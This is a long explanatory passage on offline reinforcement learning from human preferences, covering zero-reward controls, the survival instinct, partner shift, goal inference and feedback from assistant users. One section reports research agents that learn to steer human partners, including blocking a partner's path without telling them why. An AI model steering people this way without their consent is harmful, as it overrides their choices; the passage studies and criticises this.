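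Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF need different coverage. DPO needs the reference model to give a reasonable probability to every possible answer, while RLHF with bounded rewards needs this only for answers that models fairly close to the reference would give.

Suppose a request has three possible answers and the recorded pairs contain only the first two. The best policy gives them 60% and 40%. A model that gives them 57% and 38% keeps the same ratio, so it has the same DPO loss, but the other 5% goes to an answer nobody has judged. In RLHF, the model would sometimes write the third answer during training and receive a very large penalty.

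Song and colleagues tested a compromise, HyPO, which trains on the recorded pairs as DPO does but applies the penalty to fresh answers. It needs no new human judgments. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, as judged by GPT-4. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference, but full RLHF had a higher win rate. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. These are small models, and the gains are modest.

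Fixed data can be enough if it is varied, or if what people like about the recorded answers carries over to answers that weren't recorded. For example, if people prefer a fairly short answer to a long one, a model that represents length may infer that they would like a very short one even more. That inference is right if people prefer shorter answers in general, but wrong if they like only moderate brevity.

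A household robot can use only part of this approach. It can safely compute which actions a new policy would choose in recorded states and penalise unusual ones, but it can't observe the states those actions would lead to.

### What the guarantees leave out

All the bounds above concern average return, so a policy can meet them and still occasionally injure someone. Suppose the best policy earns 10 points on every trip. Another earns 10 on 999 trips out of 1,000 but scalds someone on the other, for a reward of −500. Its average of 9.49 meets a guarantee of being within 1 point of the best. A clumsy policy that earns 8.9 on every trip fails that guarantee, even though it never scalds anyone.

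Several of the proofs also assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, which limits how much any harm can count. The standard of comparison is the best policy that the log covers, which may itself be dangerous if the log contains no safe way to do the job. All these returns use the tenant's reward, so a guest's scalding counts only as much as the tenant minds it.

An operator can instead treat harm as a separate limit. The system then maximises return subject to

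$$J_c(\pi)\le b$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total of a cost, such as one for each burn, and $b$ is the most the operator will accept. A common way to solve this puts a price on the cost and raises the price until the policy meets the limit. Delivering more mugs can't then justify more burns than the limit allows. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) analyses how such constrained learning performs with a finite set of recorded preferences.

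The limit still applies to average harm, which the system has to estimate from the log. Being pessimistic about harm means assuming that an action missing from the log is more harmful than it looks.

As a further safeguard, the operator can check the finished policy on recordings that the system didn't train on, and release it only if they show with high confidence that it is safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in 1,000 causes a burn, the operator needs about 3,000 independent recorded trips without a burn in which the robot acted as the new policy would. Suppose each trip involves ten choices between two moves. If the recorded moves were chosen at random, only about one trip in 1,024 matches the new policy, so the operator needs about three million trips. If a careful driver made each of the new policy's choices 95% of the time, about 5,000 are enough. The check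 also assumes that the flat and the people in it haven't changed since the recordings.

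## Testing whether a system learned the intent or copied its data

Suppose the robot, after training on the new tenant's answers, puts her mugs on the left-hand shelf and goes round the rug. She can't tell from this alone whether it has learned what she wants or is copying the recordings of the previous tenant, who may have wanted the same things. If it is copying, it would have behaved just as well had her answers been random.

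The same doubt applies to published results. A benchmark score of 94 out of 100 suggests that a method inferred a good reward function only if the same learner would score lower with no reward.

### Taking the reward away

Shin and colleagues checked this on 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced the reward at every recorded step with zero, or with the average reward in the log, so that it contained no information about the task. They then retrained the policy and scored it by the true reward. Their measure of how much the reward matters is the *degradation*:

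$$\frac{\max(\text{true}-\text{best trivial},\ 0)}{\text{true}-\text{worst trivial}}$$

Here "true" is the score after training on the true reward. The trivial scores are those for the zero reward, the constant reward and a random policy. In the small maze, the score was 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the constant reward, 55.0 with the zero reward and 49.5 with random actions. The degradation is therefore $(104.4-56.5)/(104.4-49.5)$, or 87%, so the learner needed the reward. But for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, the degradation was 0% for four of the five logs and 1.2% for the other.

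Shin and colleagues ran their main comparison on the five tasks where the degradation was at least 20%. Two of these tasks are weak choices because the degradation only just reached 20% in the running robot task, and the true reward and the zero reward both scored 0.3 after rounding in the kitchen task.

The table puts the trivial rewards on the same scale as OPRL's scores, where 100 is the result with the true reward and 0 is random behaviour.

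| Log | Better of zero and constant reward | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 86 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 89 |
| Running robot, random log | 80 | 114 |
| Hopper, medium-quality log | 104 | 94 |

OPRL's score of 94 is good evidence that it learned the intent in the small maze, but no evidence of this in Hopper, where a constant reward scored higher. For the running robot, a learner could reach most of OPRL's score without asking a person any questions.

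The test's result also depends on the learner, and these figures are for AWR, OPRL's usual one. For Hopper's random log, the degradation was 0% with AWR, but the same formula gives 48% with CQL, so a benchmark that is useless for testing rewards with one algorithm may be reasonable with another.

### Why a learner can succeed without a reward

With a zero reward, AWR reduces to plain imitation. AWR weights each recorded action by $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. If every reward is zero, every return is zero, so every advantage is zero and every weight is $e^0=1$. The learner then copies all the recorded actions equally, and if an expert produced them, it will behave like an expert.

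A constant reward also reduces to imitation if all the recordings are equally long. If some end early, their length reveals information. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, a run of five steps returns 4.1 and a run of 20 steps returns 8.8. Suppose the engineers stopped recording whenever the robot dropped a mug. A constant positive reward would then favour actions that kept mugs in the gripper, although nobody had told the robot that dropping them was bad. A constant negative reward would instead favour short runs.

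Hopper's runs end when it falls, and its scores fit this explanation. The constant reward beat the zero reward on all five logs. On the random log, the zero reward scored 29, close to a random policy's 18, as expected from a copy of random behaviour. The constant reward scored 130 and the true reward 123.

Imitation and leaked information cannot explain every result. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. In Hopper's medium-quality log, the average run lasted 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, and a policy trained to copy the recorded behaviour lasted 541. A pessimistic learner called ATAC lasted 808 steps with the true reward and 998 with its negative, which penalises staying upright and moving forwards.

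The recorded falls were deleted from the logs with wrong rewards, but this explains little of the difference here, since deleting the falls and keeping the true reward gave 840 steps. The deletion matters more for the random log, where it raised the result with the true reward from 79 steps to 567, although the negated reward still did better, at 959.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism combined with biased data. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads outside the log, so it prefers policies that stay inside the log for the whole run. They call this preference, which results from the penalties, the *survival instinct*. The data are often biased towards good outcomes because operators stop a run when something goes wrong or use only competent policies. When most ways of staying inside the log are good ways to behave, the learner behaves well whatever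 the reward.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. It gains 1 point for reaching the key, loses 1 for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for every other step until it reaches the key, where it can stay without further penalty. The log contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops.

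A learner that copies the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. A pessimistic learner called PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible, whether it is given the true, zero, random or negated reward.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. If the log doesn't show what happens after a state at a given time, PEVI gives that state a floor value below any return the agent could get. With the zero reward, and ignoring the extra penalty for rarely recorded actions, the floor is −1. PEVI values the lava route at −1 because those episodes stop at the lava, and it values the key route at 0 because those episodes continue to the end, so it chooses the key route.

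The floor has to be low enough to outweigh the wrong reward. Under the negated reward, the agent gains 1 point for touching lava and loses 1 for reaching the key. The floor is then −2, so the lava route is worth about −1 and the key route −0.92, and the agent narrowly favors the key. With a floor of −1, it would go to the lava.

### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

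$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the log, right or wrong, and $c$ is a cost of 1 for each action that the log never shows in that state. This has the same form as a limit on burns, except that the forbidden event is leaving the data. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The log covers the best policy under the true reward, and also the solution to the constrained problem.
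- The wrong reward stays between −1 and 1.
- The learner is pessimistic enough that its policy would still do well if unrecorded actions turned out to have very low rewards.
- Accepting a tiny chance of leaving the data would increase the return under the wrong reward only slightly.
- The log has a positive bias. Every policy that stays inside it and comes close to maximising the wrong reward also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best true return.

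The learned policy then falls short of the best true return by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Its chance of reaching situations the data doesn't cover shrinks in the same way.

The theorem depends mostly on its last condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because Li and colleagues identify kinds of log that meet the condition. One is a log from an optimal policy, since acting optimally is the only way to stay within its data. Another is a log whose longer runs are closer to optimal, even if a poor policy produced all the runs.

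They also tested logs without such a bias. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than policies that copied the logs. When the logs mixed many different policies, training on wrong rewards gave worse results than training on the true one, because a policy can behave well or badly and still stay within such logs. Some learners are less robust than ATAC. On a walking task, CQL stayed up for 991 steps with the true reward and 105 with the zero reward.

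So the household robot, given a narrow log from a careful operator, would behave well almost regardless of what the tenant says. With a varied log, her answers would have more influence, including the mistaken ones.

### Safe data and unwanted data

Li and colleagues conclude from the theorem that if the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states, however wrong the reward is. The people who collected the log don't need to have acted safely throughout, because an operator can delete the unsafe parts afterwards.

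Li and colleagues tested this on 16 logs of simulated robots. They deleted every step with a recorded safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. The results were broadly comparable to those of the best specialised safety methods, which used all the data. But on two tasks where a robot has to move in a circle, ATAC's safety costs were 2.8 and 4.5, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 for the best specialised method. Li and colleagues suspect that these logs make a safe policy hard to learn. The approach also relies on someone recording which steps were unsafe, because unrecorded ones, such as those where the robot frightened the tenant's cat, can't be deleted.

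Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log may also run against the user's intention, in which case even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour. Suppose every recorded trip crosses the rug. Even if the new tenant's answers correctly give the route around it a higher reward, a pessimistic learner will penalise that route heavily because it isn't in the log, and the robot will still cross the rug. The theorem doesn't apply to this example because its first condition requires the log to cover the best policy, but a tenant can't easily tell whether the log covers what she wants.

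Li and colleagues similarly argue that an offline learner can reproduce gender or racial bias from its data, and that changing the rewards won't easily correct it.

### How later studies control for it

Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a measure of how biased a log is:

$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}})}$$

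where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the bias is 5. If the worst is 0, the bias is 1. This is stricter than the test by Shin and colleagues, because a log gets a high value only if all three wrong rewards work well.

Yang and colleagues added this control on seven simulated robot-arm tasks in their tests of OPRIDE, which chooses questions by differences in value. The table compares the results with OPRL's scores on the same tasks. OPRL and OPRIDE each had ten answers.

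| Task | Zero reward | Best of three wrong rewards | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a coffee mug | 7.6 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE clearly learned something from the answers on the coffee mug, sweeping and pushing-past-a-wall tasks. On soccer and ordinary pushing, it beat the best wrong reward by less than two points, well within the margin of error, so those scores are no evidence that it inferred the intent.

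OPRL did worse than the zero reward on six of the seven tasks. Evidently, a reward fitted to ten answers can be worse than no reward, because it pulls the policy away from good recorded behaviour. But ten is a small number of answers for OPRL, since Shin and colleagues used 15 even in a simple maze.

The control leaves out peg insertion, one of the two tasks that account for most of OPRIDE's advantage over random questions. This omission matters because Li and colleagues found that ATAC inserted the peg in 92% of attempts after training on the negated reward, compared with 82% after training on the true reward. Their logs came from a working script, mostly with added noise, whereas such noisy runs made up only 5% of the OPRIDE logs. The wrong rewards might well have failed on the OPRIDE logs, but confirming that would require running the control on peg insertion.

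FB-PbRL, by a separate team also listed as Yang and colleagues, mostly avoids D4RL because of the survival instinct. It uses logs from a program that explored without any reward, which contain much less good behaviour to copy. It also checks directly whether the preference answers matter by setting their weight to zero on two walking tasks. The method did better with every other weight tried.

Another approach is to examine the reward before training a policy on it. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* measures how well the inferred reward correlates with the official one across the whole log, and separately scores the resulting policy. Pessimism can't inflate the correlation, because computing it involves no policy. But the test works only if the official reward is a good stand-in for what the annotators wanted. The paper argues that it is, because the annotators' instructions closely matched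 it. For Hopper, for example, both favoured speed and stability. The test wouldn't work for a tenant with her own tastes, because no official reward represents them.

### Different behaviour from the same log

The most convincing evidence that OPRL can infer intent comes from experiments that used the same recordings to learn different human preferences. Shin and colleagues made 1,000 recordings of CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it, while a program pushed the cart at random for 200 steps. The pole could swing below the track and the cart could leave the screen without ending the run. They then trained three policies, each for a different preference.

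| Wanted behaviour | Average steps out of 200 in the log | Average steps with OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spin the pole clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin the pole anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The survival instinct can't easily explain these results. Every run was equally long, so a learner could not infer the intent from length, and the log contained all three kinds of movement. A learner without a reward would produce the same policy each time, and with AWR that policy would behave roughly like the log. Only the preferences differed between the three trainings, so they must account for most of the difference in behaviour.

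The policies were far from perfect, with the pole balanced for only 56% of the steps. The two spinning tasks are mirror images, so the gap between 128 and 190 probably reflects luck in the training or the choice of questions. The measure counts any spin in the right direction, although the preference was for spinning as fast as possible.

In the maze experiments, OPRL likewise used the same log to learn to circle the open maze anticlockwise and clockwise, to trace a "2" or a "Z", and to stay near the top. One of the researchers gave the answers for the anticlockwise circle.

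In the maze with a forbidden region in the middle, the robot learned from 25 questions to take a longer route around the region to its goal. This test is particularly useful because the supervisor's wish conflicts with the shortest route, so a policy that just heads for the goal would fail. But the evidence for the shapes and the detour is a set of plotted paths, which show that the behaviour is possible but don't measure its reliability.

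### What the people in the pilot taught

In OPRL's user study, six people taught the robot a goal in the medium maze. With 15 answers chosen from everyone's pooled comparisons, the policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When all 15 answers came from one person, the lowest score was 114.4.

These are good results because trivial rewards fail in this maze. The zero reward scored 34.5 and random actions scored 44.8. Even the average for a single person, 117.3, is 81% of the way from the random-action score to the true reward's score, and that improvement has to come from the person's answers. All six people also taught the robot to circle the open maze, and the circles looked nearly identical to the researcher's.

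The study tests whether people can communicate a goal, which is only part of what a tenant needs. The researchers chose the goals, so participants knew what to teach and the researchers knew what counted as success. A tenant may discover her preferences only while watching the clips, and there is no true score to compare her robot with.

The wider evidence has similar limits. The benchmark results average only three training runs and use answers generated by software, which don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind as people's do. All the robots were simulated, with no people nearby, so a policy that misinterpreted its instructions could do no harm. The experiments show that a few comparisons can steer a learner towards behaviour that its log doesn't favour, but not how often it would misinterpret what someone wants in a real kitchen.

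An operator can't safely repeat the zero-reward test in the tenant's flat, because scoring the second policy would mean running it there. But the operator can train both policies and compare the actions they choose in recorded states, without moving the robot. If the two policies always choose the same actions, the robot's good behaviour is no evidence that it used her answers. If they choose different actions at the edge of the rug, her answers have changed the robot's policy there, and the operator can ask her whether she wanted that change.

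## When the person acts alongside the system

A tenant who compares clips doesn't get in the robot's way, but if she cooks next to it, the robot has to predict her actions too. If it relies on a log recorded with the previous tenant, it may predict them wrongly.

### Partner shift

If $a$ is the robot's action and $a^H$ is the person's, the probability of the next state is

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a,a^H)$$

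Here $P$ describes the kitchen and $\pi_H$ describes the person's habits. *Partner shift* is a difference in $\pi_H$ between the log and deployment. A system that learns $T$ as a whole can't separate $P$ from $\pi_H$, so it learns the previous tenant's habits as if they were features of the kitchen.

Suppose a pot of soup is ready, and the robot can either serve it or leave a plate next to its partner, who is closer to the table. Serving the soup takes the robot a long time and is worth 6 points. If the partner picks up the plate, the soup arrives hot and is worth 10 points. If not, the soup burns and is worth nothing. The previous tenant picked up the plate 90% of the time, so leaving the plate was worth 9 points on average. The new tenant prefers to finish her chopping and picks it up only 20% of the time, so leaving it is now worth 2. If the robot still expects her to act like the previous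 tenant, it will keep putting out plates, and the soup will usually burn.

Pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake, because it penalises actions that are rare in the log, and the robot may have left a plate a hundred times, though always for someone else. Adding more partners to the log helps only partly. If half the recordings came from each tenant, the robot would value leaving the plate at 5.5 points and always serve the soup itself, for 6. A robot that could tell which kind of partner it had would average 7.5.

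Experiments have found the same problem in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soups. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) compared agents trained with copies of themselves or with other agents to agents trained with a model of human play. Those trained without the human model did very well with their usual partners, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when the agents played with real people.

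### Learning to steer a partner

A robot can also use its partner's reactions. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a system could use recordings of people playing together to learn how to get a partner to play better. They used CQL, the offline algorithm that lowers the values of actions the data doesn't support, in a simplified version of Overcooked.

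Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in which both players had the usual aim of delivering soups. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. They then rescored the recordings for two new tasks, one that doubled a soup's value if the agent's human partner delivered it and another that doubled it if the soup contained only tomatoes.

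The learned agent found a tactic for the delivery task that no recorded player had used. It put a plate on the counter near its partner and left to fetch more ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The log contained the parts of this tactic, since some players had put down plates they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The agent stitched these parts together, as in the maze, but here one of them was a person's reaction.

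Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen layout. On both the ordinary task and the new ones, the offline agent earned more on average than an agent that copied all the recordings, one that copied the ten best, and one that had trained in a simulator with a varied set of artificial partners.

A harder problem is to change what a partner does for the rest of the game, and to notice when the change has happened. Hong and colleagues gave the agent a running estimate $z$ of its partner's strategy. A network $f$ reads the last four states $x$ and produces eight numbers, and a second network $d$ uses them to predict the partner's next action. Training maximises

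$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(a^H\mid z)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards good predictions. The second penalises large jumps from the previous estimate, $p_0$, because people seldom change strategy at every step. CQL then learns a policy that takes $z$ as an extra input.

This test used 20 recorded games in each of two more layouts. One player knew that tomato soups were worth double, and the other knew only that some information was missing. The agent trained on these games learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it did much better than an agent trained with ordinary offline learning. It also beat an agent that received the same history but had no separate training in predicting the partner.

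These scores could mean that the agent was a better cook. To check, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a program that always fetched onions, whatever anyone else did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage with people probably came from how the people responded. Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because no soup is ready when a game starts and people improve with practice anyway.

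### When steering is help

Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". In their view, an agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective can leave people worse off. They give the example of recommender systems that waste people's time and polarise them. As a next step, they propose making agents properly uncertain about what they know.

Uncertainty would help when the agent has the wrong goal, but it doesn't settle whether the way the agent influences a person is acceptable. In the tomato task, the partner went for onions because nobody had told them about the bonus. A human teammate would have told them, but the agent couldn't speak, so it got in the partner's way.

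The agent's reward was also the task's reward, and it didn't account for what the partner wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes, in a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent trained on the score ruins this cook's soups. The paper argues that an assistant should follow the cook's preference even though doing so lowers the score. An agent that learned to steer people by Hong and colleagues' method would treat that preference as a mistake and try to correct it. It can't tell from the movements alone whether someone chose an ingredient because they prefer it or because they don't know a better option.

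A reasonable test is whether the person would still accept the steering if the robot explained it. Leaving a plate on the counter probably passes, since she can ignore it. Blocking her path takes away a choice, and she may well object even if the robot is right about the soup.

The plate example also limits the safety argument for training on closed logs. A system can't practise manipulation on anyone while it trains offline, but it can still put together a tactic that nobody in the log tried, and it will first use that tactic on a real partner.

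### Learning habits from a few games

Recordings of people working together are expensive, so it matters how many a system needs. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints to decide what to play. Experienced players share conventions about what a hint implies. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0.

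The challenge provides 3,079 recorded games, of which 1,858 have two players. Testing every entry with real people would be slow, so the entries play with *human proxies*. To build these, Dizdarević and colleagues first trained a network to copy the moves in about 148,000 games, then improved it through play with itself, with a penalty for departing from the copy. The improvement was necessary because the copies scored zero in 71% of the three-player games they played together. The finished proxies did so in 0.3%. The two-player proxies still predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time.

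| Method | Human games used | Average score with two-player proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a copy of human play | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Copy improved by playing with itself | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Copy alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Best response to a copy of human play | About 100,000 | 22.6 |

Off-belief learning, which discourages agents from developing private conventions, did better with no human data than any method did with the small log. The copy was still the best of these methods at predicting human moves, but it couldn't recover once a game had left the situations it had seen.

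The choice of recordings may have made this worse. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found that the open set of two-player games leaves out any game that ended in three mistakes or scored below 13. The average score in this set is 23.45, compared with 18.52 in a wider collection from the same website. This small set is therefore close to a log of expert play, with few examples of people recovering from bad positions.

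A change of partner also affects test scores. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a version of off-belief learning averaged 19.7 with the challenge's proxy but 5.2 with another Hanabi bot. Claude Sonnet 5, using a basic set of human conventions, scored 13.5 and 12.8 with the same two partners. A high score with one artificial partner is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will play with another, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies still need to play with people.

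Studies with human partners suggest that adapting to them helps. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent that adjusted to its partner's skill and style scored 22% to 47% higher with people than a competing method did. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), each participant played with three unnamed agents. They rated coordination with the agent that predicted their intentions at 5.0 out of 7, and with the other two at 3.7 and 3.3.

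### Using a log to design the robot's job

Before training a robot to work with someone, a designer has to decide what the robot should observe and maximise. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use logged data to make both decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do, using data recorded under a different policy. Singh and colleagues train an offline policy for each candidate set of observations and keep the set whose policy has the highest estimated return. They choose the reward function that best separates a good policy from a bad one.

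They applied this to a NASA simulation in which a person tracks a target, watches for alarms, manages fuel and answers radio calls. The "robot" is software that can take over one task at a time. The log came from nine people. Based on the log, it worked better to combine task data with physiological data such as heart rate, and to use a reward that both penalised bad performance and rewarded good performance. Nineteen people then did two sessions, one with a set of fixed rules and the other with either the offline policy or a version that kept learning during the session.

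| Measure (lower is better) | Fixed rules | Offline policy | Offline policy, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, pixels | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Response to alarms, seconds | 12.4 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| Fuel failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

The offline policy handled tracking and alarms better than the rules did, but fuel problems occurred nearly twice as often with it. People still trusted it more, rating it 3.5 out of 5 against 3.0 for the rules. Live learning improved results on the radio but worsened them on the alarms, so more data from the current partner didn't always help.

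Singh and colleagues first tried the method on Lunar Lander, where they could check the estimates against the policies' true returns. One estimator ranked three policies correctly but valued them at about 9,226, 9,237 and 9,245, when their true returns were −154, −113 and 139. Such estimates can help a designer choose between policies, but they can't establish that the chosen policy is good enough to use near people.

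A deeper problem with the choice of reward is that a reward function can separate a skilled policy from a random one very clearly and still measure something the person doesn't care about. The test result was also close. Singh and colleagues define the best reward as the one with the largest gap in average return, but they chose one with a gap of 2.14 over another with a gap of 2.17 because it did better on two other measures of separation.

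### Inferring the goal during the task

A robot can use the log to learn what people tend to want, then infer what a particular person wants as they work together. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of this, called BLR-HAC. In its simulated task, a person picks up an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong.

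A large network first trains on recordings of 1,000 simulated people with different preferences. It then uses the recent history to produce a table with a score for every object in every location. After that, only the table changes. When the person corrects the robot, BLR-HAC lowers the score of the place the robot chose and raises the score of the place the person chose by the same amount. Suppose a mug scores 2 for the right-hand shelf and 1.5 for the left. If the step size is 1 and the person moves the mug to the left, the right-hand score falls to 1 and the left-hand score rises to 2.5, so the robot will put the mug on the left next time.

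With 25 objects and 25 locations, each update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for retraining the large network. The robot can therefore learn between one mug and the next without making her wait. The correction changes the scores for that mug only, so any guess about similar mugs has to come from the pretrained network.

Before any updates to the table, BLR-HAC put 77% of objects in the right place with five objects and five locations, 67% with ten of each, and 41% with 25. A similar network that didn't produce a table placed 73%, 60% and 16% correctly. When Newman and colleagues changed the simulated person's preferences after ten rounds, BLR-HAC's accuracy fell less than the other methods' did, but in the largest task the retrained network recovered faster. The people in these tests were all simulated, and they corrected every mistake, which a busy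 cook might not do.

Goals can also change halfway through a task. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a robot keeps several lists of the person's past actions that might still matter. If no recipe fits any of the lists, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then discards the most specialised actions first, such as switching on a blender, which is useful in fewer recipes than fetching berries. It also chooses its own next steps partly to reveal the new goal, a form of the gentle probing described earlier.

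In simulations of all 870 possible switches among 30 recipes, the robot identified the right goal sooner than a standard method that uses only recent actions. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait, and the robot detected the change when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender. But the robot needed every recipe in advance. Ghose and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to influence people's goals for assuming that people are unsure and open to persuasion, which is not true of someone who has already decided what to make.

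Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, removed the fixed list. Their method, BALI, combines what a person does with a vague request such as "something sweet and healthy", and uses a language model to suggest possible dishes. It asks a question when

$$H(g)>C(t)\log n$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of its beliefs about the goal, $n$ is the number of dishes it is considering, and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting, which falls as time passes since the last question. Suppose the cost is 0.5. With four equally likely dishes, the entropy is 1.39 and the threshold is 0.69, so the robot asks. With two dishes at 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.35, so it carries on. If the cost is 1, it never asks, because entropy can't exceed $\log n$.

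| Method, over 967 simulated meals | Robot's mistakes per meal | Goal guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
| Inference from conversation alone | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

BALI asked about two questions per meal. Without them, it was hardly better than the other methods at naming the dish, but it made far fewer mistakes because many steps are useful for several dishes. Prior experience still made a large difference. With the full list of recipes and many recorded ways to cook each one, BALI's mistakes fell to 0.12 per meal without questions and to none with them. The real robot was tested on only three meals, all with members of the research group, and each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. BALI also assumes that the person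 doesn't change her mind.

### What users of AI assistants wanted

Deployed AI assistants produce the largest logs of people working with a machine. People rarely rate an answer, but they often write another message, which may show whether the answer was what they wanted.

Most follow-up messages contain little feedback on the previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The model labelled about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some complaints were unjustified, such as objections to a proper refusal.

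A follow-up alone is also a poor signal of failure. In a pilot study, *MonitrLLM* (2026) found that users reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-ups and 12% of those without. About 62% of conversations had follow-ups. A system that flagged every conversation with a follow-up would catch about 80% of the reported failures, but about 70% of the conversations it flagged would have no reported failure. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5.

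Language models can judge the content of the messages more precisely. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model rated how satisfied users were, and human reviewers agreed with its ratings in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers were reading the same conversations, so their agreement shows that the model interprets messages much as other readers do, and both could be wrong about what the user thought.

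In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people work on tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models, and privately note why they sent messages and what they thought of the answers. In one example, a user asks how to prepare for a trip and gets a standard checklist. She thinks that it is generic and that it leaves out the conference she is travelling to, but in her next message she only asks for a more structured version.

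Three leading models of early 2026 then tried to infer these notes from the conversations. Another model scored how well each guess matched from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.9 for people's reasons and 2.5 for their reactions, even though the models could usually see the user's next message when guessing a reaction. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but only 450 were evident in the messages. Writing notes may have made people more critical than usual, so the true gap could be smaller.

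The purpose of a conversation also affects what a follow-up means. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, where people mostly did everyday tasks, with LMSYS-chat-1M, where they came to evaluate models and often set odd or badly defined problems. Someone testing an assistant may push back just to see what happens. In another case of partner shift, a system that learned from those reactions would misread a user who pushes back because the answer was wrong.

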